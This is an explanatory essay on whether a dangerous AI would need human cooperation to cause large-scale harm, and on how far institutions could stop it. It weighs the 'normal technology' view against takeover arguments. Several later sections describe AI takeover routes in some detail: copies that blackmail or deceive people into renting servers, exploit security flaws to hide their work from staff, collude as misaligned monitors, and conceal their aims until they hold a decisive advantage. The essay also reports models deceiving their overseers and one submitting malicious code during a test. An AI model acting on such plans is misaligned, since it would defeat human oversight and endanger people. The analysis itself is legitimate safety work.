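# Whether dangerous AI needs human cooperation to cause large-scale harm, and how far human institutions can stop it

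## What the question is and what counts as human cooperation

Whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could do harm on the scale of a war or a pandemic depends partly on the system and partly on the people around it. Software has no body or legal standing and runs on machines that people own. Most of what it does in the world depends on someone's account, equipment or decision. Some writers on AI risk find this reassuring, because they think a dangerous system would need human help and institutions can refuse it. Institutions here are the organisations and rules that constrain action, such as courts, regulators, armies, companies, professions and markets. Other writers think an AI could steal or buy human help or do without it, or that people will offer it freely until they can no longer withdraw it.

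Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all early figures in computing, raised this worry, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report describes a range of expert opinion today, from those who consider a loss of human control implausible to those who think it likely enough to deserve attention. They disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave, and where people will use them.

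### Dangerous systems and the harms they might do

An AI system can be dangerous because of its own aims or its user's. A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Developers train modern systems rather than programming their aims directly, and a system can learn the wrong aims from its training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

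In misuse, the system does what its operator asks, and the operator wants harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current methods of preventing misalignment plausibly make misuse easier, since a system that reliably follows its operator also serves a malicious one well. A misaligned system may have no willing human partner, whereas a misused system has at least one from the start. For misuse, the remaining question is whether everyone else can stop the system and its operator.

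The experimental evidence that AI systems might resist human control is suggestive but thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of eight relevant traits, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate without human help. It rated the evidence overall as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. No study scored high on whether its results would carry over to real use. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the rating is weak evidence about the systems of December 2026. The review also leaves out cases where people hand over control, which are half of the dispute.

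Large-scale harm can mean at least three outcomes, and an AI would need different things to cause each. Mass casualties require the least, because a single attack can kill a great many people, and the attacker need not survive the response or hold on to anything afterwards. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a harm catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but still allows for recovery.

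Causing human extinction would require far more, because people live across the globe in very different conditions. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that anyone who argues that AI would cause extinction must also explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. An AI whose aims required it to outlast its victims would also need to be self-sufficient, meaning able to maintain and extend its own hardware, power supply and factories without people.

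A lasting loss of human control need not kill anybody. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, calls it disenfranchisement, meaning that humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. If AI systems gain that control against people's will, it is usually called takeover. For the loss to last, the new arrangement has to withstand every later attempt to reverse it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts a case as loss of control only if regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole scheme on the difference between these two cases, since control can still be regained in the first. Usage varies, and Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, reserve "strict" loss of control for permanent events of the greatest severity, such as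 extinction.

People can lose control of something without an AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, enough disruption can make people lose control of their food supply, for example, even if no machine controls it.

### Capability and power

Capability is what an AI system can do when somebody gives it a task and the means to do it. Power is the ability to change the world as one intends, and it depends on resources, access and position as well as capability. For example, a mediocre engineer with a login to a power grid's control room can black out a city, and so has more power over the grid than a gifted engineer without a login.

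Political theorists and psychologists made similar distinctions before the present debate. Brian Barry, as quoted in *power and luck* (2012), defined power as the ability to change outcomes in the direction one desires, and Pratto (2020) traces it to a party's capacity combined with what the environment makes possible. Stix and colleagues apply much the same idea to AI by looking at the setting in which a system works, the resources within its reach and the permissions it holds, rather than at its capabilities. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) likewise treats capability as potential, with consequences that depend on organisations, infrastructure, markets and rules. The dispute over human cooperation is about whether a capable system can turn its capability into power without anyone's permission.

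### Five kinds of human involvement

A regional power grid is a good test case because operators are already bringing AI into it. According to RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, they use it to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, so the grid runs second by second, much faster than human operators can respond. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy announced 278 AI research projects, including one for a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine", as POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reported. For now the stated aim is to assist people. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which is testing such tools with Amazon's cloud business, wants them to "augment human oversight" in the control room, as one of its researchers put it in AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*.

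Suppose some years from now an AI controls such a grid against the wishes of the people who depend on it. People could have contributed to this in five ways.

People built the AI system and keep it running. Engineers trained the model, a data-centre company supplies it with chips and electricity, and line crews replace the transformers. None of them needs to know what the AI is doing with the grid.

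People may have granted the AI authority. The utility first let the AI recommend which power plants to run, then let it issue the orders with an operator signing off. Later the utility dropped the sign-off, because the operator approved everything and slowed the response. Giving an AI authority over decisions that people used to make is called ceding control. It can happen without a formal decision, because users tend to defer to a system they have seen perform well. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) describes this as informal authority. Competition also pushes people to cede control. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that rivals will delegate because they would fall behind if they didn't.

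Some people may have helped because they were paid or deceived. A contractor took a well-paid job fitting controllers at substations for a client he never met. A technician reset a password because her manager appeared to have told her to. Stix and colleagues warn that advanced systems could manipulate poorly informed users into granting them wider permissions. Deception can also reach the top of an organisation. *AI Deception* (2023) describes the possibility that people nominally in charge of AI systems become figureheads. The utility's board, for example, would still meet every month and read reports written by the AI.

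In societal retreat, by contrast, people gradually stop running, contesting or policing an area of life, until nobody is left there to oppose an AI. Suppose a utility stops hiring operators, the engineers who know how to restart the grid by hand retire, and the regulator lets its technical staff go. After ten years, nobody outside the system understands the grid well enough to dispute a decision about it. New York auditors have already cited utilities' "growing dependency" on AI as a risk, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

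Finally, people may see the danger and fail to act. For example, engineers might warn that the AI has begun to route power in ways nobody asked for, but switching it off would black out the region in January, so the utility waits until spring and the state government waits for the utility to act. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith allows for such cases, in which people either cannot correct a power-seeking system or will not accept the consequences of correcting it.

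The AI could also enter the grid's control network through a software flaw, without needing permission, a bribe or a vacant post. This would be direct acquisition, which means an AI getting money, computing power, access or influence that nobody authorised it to have. People would then have contributed only by building the model and the network, creating the flaw, and keeping the machines running.

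Grey and Segerie class a regional power cut as a local harm. The example of a captured grid therefore illustrates how control might pass to an AI, but capturing a grid would not by itself amount to any of the three outcomes above.

### The claim in dispute

Human cooperation, in the broad sense, is anything people do that an AI's plan relies on, whether or not they know about the plan. Every AI disaster needs cooperation in this sense, because people design the chips, train the model and pay for the electricity. But this dependence doesn't show that those people can prevent a disaster by refusing to cooperate, just as a car thief's dependence on the factory that made the car doesn't show that the carmaker can prevent the theft.

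The stronger claim is that large-scale harm requires cooperation that people know they are giving and can withdraw in time to prevent the harm. This reference sorts the arguments using three tests taken from that claim, and its terms for them are not standard. Cooperation is needed if the plan fails without it, known if the people giving it understand what they are contributing to, and withdrawable if they can stop while the harm can still be prevented. The grid case has mixed results on these tests.

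| Involvement | Needed? | Known? | Withdrawable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and running the system | Yes, until the AI is self-sufficient | As ordinary work, yes; as help to the AI's plan, no | At first; later only at the price of a blackout |
| Granting authority | Not if the AI can break in | Yes, though the later consequences may not be | While staff can still run the grid by hand |
| Helping for pay or under deception | Only for jobs that software and machines cannot do | No | Once somebody uncovers the scheme |
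| Retreating | No, but it removes opposition | Seldom, since it happens one post at a time | Slowly, because skills take years to rebuild |
| Seeing the danger and not acting | Yes, if people could still stop the AI | Yes | Until the means of stopping it are gone |

Institutions have their best chance in the second row, early on, when a utility knows what it is handing over and can take it back. An AI able to break in could gain control without that handover.

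Delegation alone is therefore weak evidence of danger. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people who delegate may keep effective decision rights, replacements for the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. For the grid, that means trained operators, a second supplier, and a regulator who can order a switch away from the AI. When the last of these safeguards disappears matters more than when the AI took over dispatching.

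Being able to withdraw cooperation gives people leverage only if losing it would hurt the AI's plans. Mohseni (2026) models this as a bargaining problem in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. People and an AI with no concern for them divide one unit of resources, and people get a share *x*. The AI's output is *κ*(1 − *x*), where *κ* is its capability, as long as people receive enough to keep their labour and infrastructure going. Without that labour and infrastructure, the AI's productivity falls to a fraction *θ*, which measures its independence from people.

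The AI produces *κθ* if it keeps everything and does without people, and *κ*(1 − *x*) if it supports them, so it gains from supporting them only when 1 − *x* is greater than *θ*. Let *m* be the larger of two shares, the one people need to be as well off as they were before AI and the one that keeps labour and infrastructure going. An arrangement that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists exactly when *θ* < 1 − *m*. If *m* is a quarter, such an arrangement is possible as long as the AI alone would have less than three quarters of its full productivity.

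The AI's capability cancels out of this condition. People therefore have leverage over even a very capable AI if it still depends on them. If it doesn't, their only leverage is the damage they could do to it, even if it is less capable. In the model, a fully independent AI has reason to accept terms that keep people above their old standard only if the damage they could do, as a fraction of its full output, exceeds the share of resources they need. Mohseni assumes rather than derives that growing capability reduces both kinds of leverage, so a defender of institutions can accept the mathematics and reject that assumption.

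### Where the views part

The dispute is mostly about AI agents, systems that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out tasks with many steps. As of December 2026, agents working alone or in large teams often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that agents could not yet operate autonomously for long, but noted that the length of task they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) counts two incidents of July 2026 as cases of lost control. One occurred during an OpenAI model evaluation and affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the other, a model being tested at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute says no harm resulted.

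Researchers disagree about where such systems lead. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, because AI gains control only where they grant it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) sets out the opposing view that misaligned systems could gain the key levers of power for themselves. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in work, government and culture, without any revolt by AI.

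They disagree on four questions of fact. Can AI systems get money, computing power and access without authorisation? How long will AI systems need people to build, repair and move things in the physical world? Did institutional resistance to earlier technologies last? And how well have institutions restrained AI, and the companies that make it, up to December 2026?

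## The view that AI gains power only where people grant it

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, gave this view its fullest statement in April 2025. They call AI a "normal" technology, in the same category as electricity and the internet. They expect it to bring great change, but over decades and with people in charge. They intend the label as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat AI. They present a worldview and what they consider the median outcome, and don't try to prove that AI could never escape control.

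### Why capability is not enough

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's effects depend on its power rather than its intelligence. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Writers on AI risk often argue instead that people dominate other species because they are more intelligent, so a more intelligent machine would dominate people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can place different species on a single scale of intelligence.

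Narayanan and Kapoor therefore split the path to disaster into two steps. Rising capability might give AI systems more power, and powerful AI systems might then escape human control. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, tend to assume that such a system will gain power, so they hope to prevent disaster through alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the aims their developers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining that much power.

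Patel (2026) similarly argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin's power came largely from a party, an army and a secret police.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean because he draws on what millions of people have worked out and on the systems through which they coordinate. Grace argues that extra intelligence adds little to these advantages. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. So we should not expect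 an AI somewhat cleverer than one person to produce better weapons than a whole society can.

How much anyone can draw on society's shared resources depends on whether other people employ, pay, listen to or elect them. Grace notes that people may choose to grant AI systems few of these advantages. For example, an AI whose owners keep everything it earns builds up no wealth of its own. But she also thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and coordinating with each other, and that they might take power in the long run if nothing else changed. Her argument works best against a single system slightly above human level. She says it doesn't rule out great progress by many AI systems whose combined abilities exceed those of a large group of people, and developers now run agents in large teams.

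Some social scientists go further and deny that today's models are early forms of agents. They describe a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, as a social technology like a market or a bureaucracy. A market compresses what millions of people want and can make into prices, and a bureaucracy compresses their lives into categories and statistics. A language model compresses what people have written and indirectly connects its users with those people. These social scientists expect AI to change relations among people, as markets and bureaucracies did, without having any desires of its own.

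That is only partly reassuring. The same scholars note that markets and bureaucracies can seem monstrous to the people they harm. An AI system can also take unauthorised steps whether or not it wants anything in a human sense. For example, the model that submitted malicious code to a real software project in July 2026 did so while carrying out a test.

### Where people can hold AI back

Narayanan and Kapoor next claim that AI's benefits and risks arise more when people deploy it than when developers build it. They draw on the study of how innovations spread, and Narayanan divides the process into four stages in his slides for a talk on the essay.

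| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Systems that can do a task often can't do it reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | People need time to learn, and worry about safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

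Their best example of a delay between having a product and using it safely comes from medicine. The software company Epic supplied hospitals with a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still used decades-old statistical methods. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years because developers could expand their road tests only as fast as safety allowed.

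Each delay gives somebody a chance to intervene. A developer can hold back a product, a hospital can decline to buy it, and a regulator can withdraw a licence. The self-driving company Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, a more careful rival. Narayanan and Kapoor think Cruise failed because it was careless. They admit that social media went differently, since researchers still argue over which harms the platforms caused, customers did not punish the companies, and regulators were slow.

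In September 2025 they restated the thesis in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter they had renamed after the essay. They stress that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. An AI that rewrote its own code would still have to wait for the results of a drug trial, for example. This is their answer to recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI will build better AI in an accelerating loop. In a footnote, they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves such a loop, though they thought at the time that the field was nowhere near it. That concession matters more now because AI does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories.

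Narayanan and Kapoor call letting AI do larger tasks from start to finish an "ever-present temptation". But they expect the resulting risks to act as a "natural check against ceding too much control", because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using. They prefer audits, live monitoring, automatic cut-offs and the security principle of least privilege (giving each system only the access its task requires) to having a person approve every action. A person who must approve everything ends up rubber-stamping or loses out to a less careful competitor.

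This check depends on errors that are visible and hurt whoever delegated the task. A utility will soon take back control from an AI that causes blackouts, but it has no such reason to act if the AI performs well for five years, even if by then the utility could no longer run the grid without it.

### The argument in premises

Narayanan and Kapoor don't number their steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

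1. An AI needs power as well as capability to do large-scale harm.
2. Power depends on resources, access and position that lie outside the AI, so the AI can't supply them by improving its own design.
3. People and organisations control these things, and an AI gets them only if somebody hands them over.
4. People hand them over in stages, starting where mistakes are cheap, and stop if the AI misbehaves.
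5. So an AI can get enough power for large-scale harm only if people keep granting it access after seeing how it behaves, and institutions can prevent the harm by refusing.

Most people on the other side could accept the first two premises. The argument depends on the third, which doesn't follow from the second. A bank's money lies outside the burglar, but a burglar who is good enough to beat the vault can take it without anybody handing it over. Likewise, whether an AI can take money or access depends on its capability compared with the defences around them. Capability therefore still matters at the step where Narayanan and Kapoor hoped to make it irrelevant.

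They do consider an AI agent that "escapes" and copies itself. They treat it as a case of misalignment and say the main defence is to protect the things an AI might attack, through hardened infrastructure, better cybersecurity and the existing controls on money and safety. This may well be right, but it depends on how strong those defences are, and the slow uptake of AI in hospitals is very little evidence of that.

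The fourth premise, that people extend trust in stages, holds up well when the system is clumsy. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before giving it anything important to do. The harder case is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well under test and misbehaves once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI to detect deception, and rely on further defences if a deceptive model gets through.

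They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements resolved the question. Calling the risk speculative in this sense doesn't imply that it is small.

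In terms of the three tests, deception means that the cooperation isn't known, and a break-in means that it isn't needed.

### Bold adopters and informal use

In 2025, the blogger and doctor Scott Alexander and his colleagues in the AI Futures Project replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes far more capable than people within a few years. They think Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, when the boldest ones set the pace. In 2025, for example, the social network X updated its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X briefly took Grok down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

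The AI Futures Project also argues that people adopt AI without going through their institutions. A doctor can type a case into a chatbot without the meetings, contract and staff training that a hospital goes through to adopt a sepsis tool. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

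Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures combine trivial uses with serious ones. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors in 2024 used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered its slower "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. All of these numbers are now old. They are also weak evidence of how much authority people have given up, because they measure use, and a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion can still ignore it.

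Informal use is a bigger problem for the claim about institutions than for the claim about people. A doctor who consults a chatbot against hospital policy has still chosen to do so. But the hospital can't withdraw permission it never gave, and it may not know the doctor is using the chatbot.

Which organizations adopt AI may matter more than how many do. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the decisive adopters are the AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories face little regulation, know how to use their own systems and want them to speed up research. In one survey, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. In 2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies.

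Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay because it involves classified capabilities and dynamics that need a separate analysis. The AI Futures Project objects that this exclusion affects the civilian argument too, because armed forces depend on the same companies as everyone else, so military competition will discourage governments from restraining those companies. The objection seems right, and it applies beyond arms races, because a general argument that institutions can prevent large-scale harm has to cover the institutions that own the weapons.

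*AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that this wouldn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

### Controls against a more capable opponent

Alexander and his colleagues take their main objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's controls from a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all attackers into Mossad (the Israeli intelligence service) and not-Mossad. In the joke, a good password and some care with email will keep out everyone except Mossad, which nothing will keep out.

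Ordinary cybersecurity relies on assumptions that usually hold. Defenders know that their own spam filter isn't working against them, attackers have limited resources to spend on any one target, and even a successful hacker leaves the police and the courts in place. An AI far more capable than the defenders could break all these assumptions. Intelligence agencies, which do face opponents of that kind, also worry about their own staff's loyalty, and the AI Futures Project sees alignment as the equivalent of that loyalty for AI.

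The group thinks controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, because they give people time to find something better. It is more doubtful about using AI to guard against AI. If the defender's AI is also misaligned, the two systems might make a deal, as the American and Chinese systems do in the worst branch of *AI 2027*. A scenario can show that such a deal is conceivable, but it is not evidence of how likely one is.

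Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander's response point by point because they felt it "mostly talks past us". They disagree with him that recursive self-improvement is the crux, since they think the obstacles outside the system would remain. Alexander also argues that evolution on the savannah is unlikely to have brought human forecasting to its limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never based human ability on biology. They think human abilities grow with tools, including AI, so the fair comparison is between an AI and trained people using AI. They expect no large gap between the two in forecasting, or in persuading people to act against their own interests.

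Their complaint is fair when applied to forecasting, but it does less to answer the Mossad objection. That objection requires only that AI outclass whoever defends a particular target, which might be a small hospital with old software and one overworked technician, rather than the best-equipped people in the world. The newsletter's 2025 guide says controlling AI without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". That may be true for a company that monitors its own system and decides what access to give it. It's much less obviously true for everyone else, whose systems the same AI might reach over the internet.

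### Misuse and the case for resilience

By 2026 many readers, including the journalist Derek Thompson, accepted the economic half of the thesis but doubted the safety half. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, conceding that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption.

Slow diffusion limits how fast AI changes jobs and the economy, and probably how fast organisations hand it authority, but it doesn't limit misuse. A hospital that adopts AI has to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and worry about lawsuits, while a criminal group only has to get hold of a model. Slow diffusion could even make misuse worse, if attackers take up new tools in weeks and the people who run hospitals and water systems take years. Even if AI gains power only where people grant it, that doesn't prevent misuse,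 because attackers grant it willingly.

The concession clarifies the 2025 essay more than it reverses it. Narayanan and Kapoor already held that the main defences against misuse had to lie downstream of the model. They gave the example of phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords. A model can't determine whether a persuasive email it is asked to write is meant for marketing or fraud, so spam filters, browser warnings and staff training protect people better than a model's refusals do. But readers of the original essay could easily have concluded that slow adoption was itself a safeguard against catastrophe, which the May essay rules out for misuse.

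That leaves resilience, which Kapoor and Narayanan define as the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their main precedent is software security. Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to find its flaws, have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders had the advantage because they used the same tools and had better access to their own systems. In biology, an attacker with AI advice still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders, and governments can track dangerous materials, whether or not the attacker used AI.

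They acknowledge that the earlier transitions were painful. For a while attackers had the advantage on the internet, and 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites offline. They think AI might give attackers the advantage again, and that poorly defended systems, such as those of schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, will be at real risk.

The main alternative is nonproliferation, or limiting who can get powerful AI. Kapoor and Narayanan think it would fail because AI has no bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, which has made nuclear weapons easier to control. In May 2026 they judged that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only months behind the best closed ones. If so, restrictions would delay wider access by a few months, unless governments kept extending them to more models and more research. Kapoor and Narayanan don't object to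 some restrictions, such as testing models before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

Building resilience demands a lot of institutions, and they may not do it even if they can. In his slides on the 2025 essay, Narayanan described society's preparation for catastrophic risks as "on track", with work still to do. In May 2026 he and Kapoor called the US government's record on resilience underwhelming. The work requires new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they doubt that the federal government is good at any of this. They warn that if it doesn't improve, it may be forced into more burdensome and less effective measures. Their case for safety now depends on investments that, by their own account, governments have mostly not made.

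Resilience also works better against some harms than others. A company can restore its files from a backup after a cyberattack. A society can recover from a pandemic but can't bring back the people who died, so most of the protection has to come from prevention. A lasting takeover is by definition one that people failed to recover from, so resilience can help only by stopping it early.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the defences they recommend against misuse would also protect against misaligned AI. This is plausible for most of their proposals. Early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government would help under either view of AI. But they also want governments to promote competition and open models, so that no single company or model becomes a point of failure. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent AI harder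 to control, if one ever existed. They advise going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course.

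## The view that capable AI can take power for itself

Several writers argue that a capable AI with the wrong aims could take away people's power to change course, whether or not anybody had granted it authority. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Holden Karnofsky gave a version that doesn't depend on AI being superhuman in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the starkest version, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). If anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, they write, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Kraus reviewed the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) and found that thesis unproven, but thought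 it far too early for sceptics to declare victory.

Karnofsky leaves aside why an AI would turn on people. He asks readers to suppose that people, for some odd reason, keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and then asks who would win. He uses "defeat" to mean that AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He thinks anyone who accepts that AI could do this should already be worried, because few other things could end civilisation if they tried.

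### Why most aims call for resources

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that an AI with almost any long-term aim would seek power. Money, computing power and influence help with nearly every goal, and being switched off or retrained gets in the way. The paper compares this to Stockfish, a chess program that captures pieces because that helps it win, not out of hostility. On this view, we can expect a capable misaligned system to gather resources and avoid shutdown even if we can't guess its ultimate aim. People would be in its way because they use resources it could use and because they could build a rival AI.

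This view applies only to systems that pursue long-term aims. A system that only answered questions, however well, would have little use for money. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* points out that Yudkowsky and Soares assume, with hardly any argument, that nobody will soon be able to build a superintelligence without such aims. MIRI replies that solving problems over long periods is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Whether or not the assumption holds for superintelligence, it fits the systems companies want to sell, because they are building agents to complete long tasks.

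An AI that wanted resources might also get them by trade. In economics, even a party that is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that this holds only until the stronger party has more to gain by overpowering the weaker, and that people did not keep trading with horses once they had cars. In Mohseni's bargaining model, people likewise keep their leverage only while the AI depends on them or fears the damage they could do. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* calls the general argument that harmful aims lead to catastrophe "suggestive but not watertight", which seems about right for this step too.

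### A workforce made of copies

In Bostrom's account, an AI starts out strong in some skills and uses them to acquire others. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary written for an online reading group on his book, lists six that would matter most in a takeover: improving its own intelligence, planning, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and earning money. He calls one of these a superpower only if the AI is far better at it than the rest of civilisation combined. In his scenario, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself and eventually does most of that work alone. It then plans in secret while appearing friendly, and finally acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people to remove opposition.

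Karnofsky thinks the danger doesn't depend on any of this. He imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Adapting figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes 10³⁰ calculations to train the system and 10¹⁴ calculations per second to run it. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, or it could run 300 million copies for a year each. That is over a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

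The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing power it takes to train the system compared with running it. A system that took a ten-thousandth as much computing power to train, but just as much to run, would yield about 30,000 copies, comparable to the staff of a large company rather than the population of a large country. Karnofsky expects the copies to make up any shortfall by earning money to rent more machines and by finding ways to run more copies on each machine.

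The copies would also need somewhere to run where nobody could switch them off. Karnofsky suggests that they might use deception, blackmail or promises of good treatment later to recruit people who would rent servers and buy property in their own names. To the authorities, the operation would look like a trading firm. Or the copies might exploit security flaws in their company's servers so that its staff see them working on profitable projects while they do something else. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect an AI to begin by paying or blackmailing people, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). They mention a chatbot on the social network X whose followers donated cryptocurrency after it asked for money to rent a server, though those followers knew they were paying a chatbot.

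Karnofsky thinks that keeping human-level AI rare would not remove the danger, because a single copy that broke out of its server would have almost no other AI competing with it for the world's many computers.

Some parts of the plan require much more ability than others. The division below is rough and assumes that the copies share an aim.

| Step | Many copies at human level | What superhuman ability would add |
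|---|---|---|
| Earning money | Enough, if they can do well-paid remote work | Faster growth |
| Recruiting people | Enough for hiring, fraud and threats | Persuading people who are on their guard |
| Breaking into computers | Enough against weak targets | Access to the best-defended ones |
| Research | Enough for progress at the pace experiments allow | Weapons that nobody has prepared for |
| Staying hidden | Doubtful, since one clumsy copy among millions could expose the rest | Deceiving experts who examine the model itself |
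| Defeating armies | Only with human allies, robots or captured weapons | Possibly winning with few allies |

Karnofsky's version therefore relies more on human help than Bostrom's does. If the AI has no weapons that outclass everyone else's, it needs people to rent the buildings and people or machines to do the fighting.

### Waiting for a decisive lead

MIRI expects a superintelligence to make itself "indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively". Either would defeat human institutions. People can't refuse to help with a plan they haven't detected. If the AI is indispensable, they may know what it is doing but find that stopping it would wreck their economy.

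Karnofsky thinks imperfect concealment could be enough. He expects people to catch some systems stealing or lying and to go on using AI anyway. He notes that revolutions also have warning signs, but that a population can go from peace to fighting very quickly once people see a chance of winning together. In his scenario, most AI systems likewise behave well until they see such a chance, and people keep making more of them because they are profitable.

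In Bostrom's account, the AI waits until it has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that this advantage is relative to the opposition, so technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. World domination may also be much harder to achieve than destruction, since an attacker might kill a large part of humanity and still be unable to rule the survivors.

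Grace (2014) opened an online discussion of the idea in *Superintelligence 7*, and participants tested it against the years when only the United States had atomic bombs. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities before the Soviet Union could respond. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing a great deal of territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing to the Germans in 1941 and 1942. Grace added that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that a small group would have found it much harder to dominate the rest.

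The United States didn't try. Bostrom thinks an AI might, because many of the things that hold people back from using such a lead would not apply to it. For example, Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* explains that people are reluctant to stake all they have on an even chance of doubling it. An AI that cared only about the total might take a gamble that no government would.

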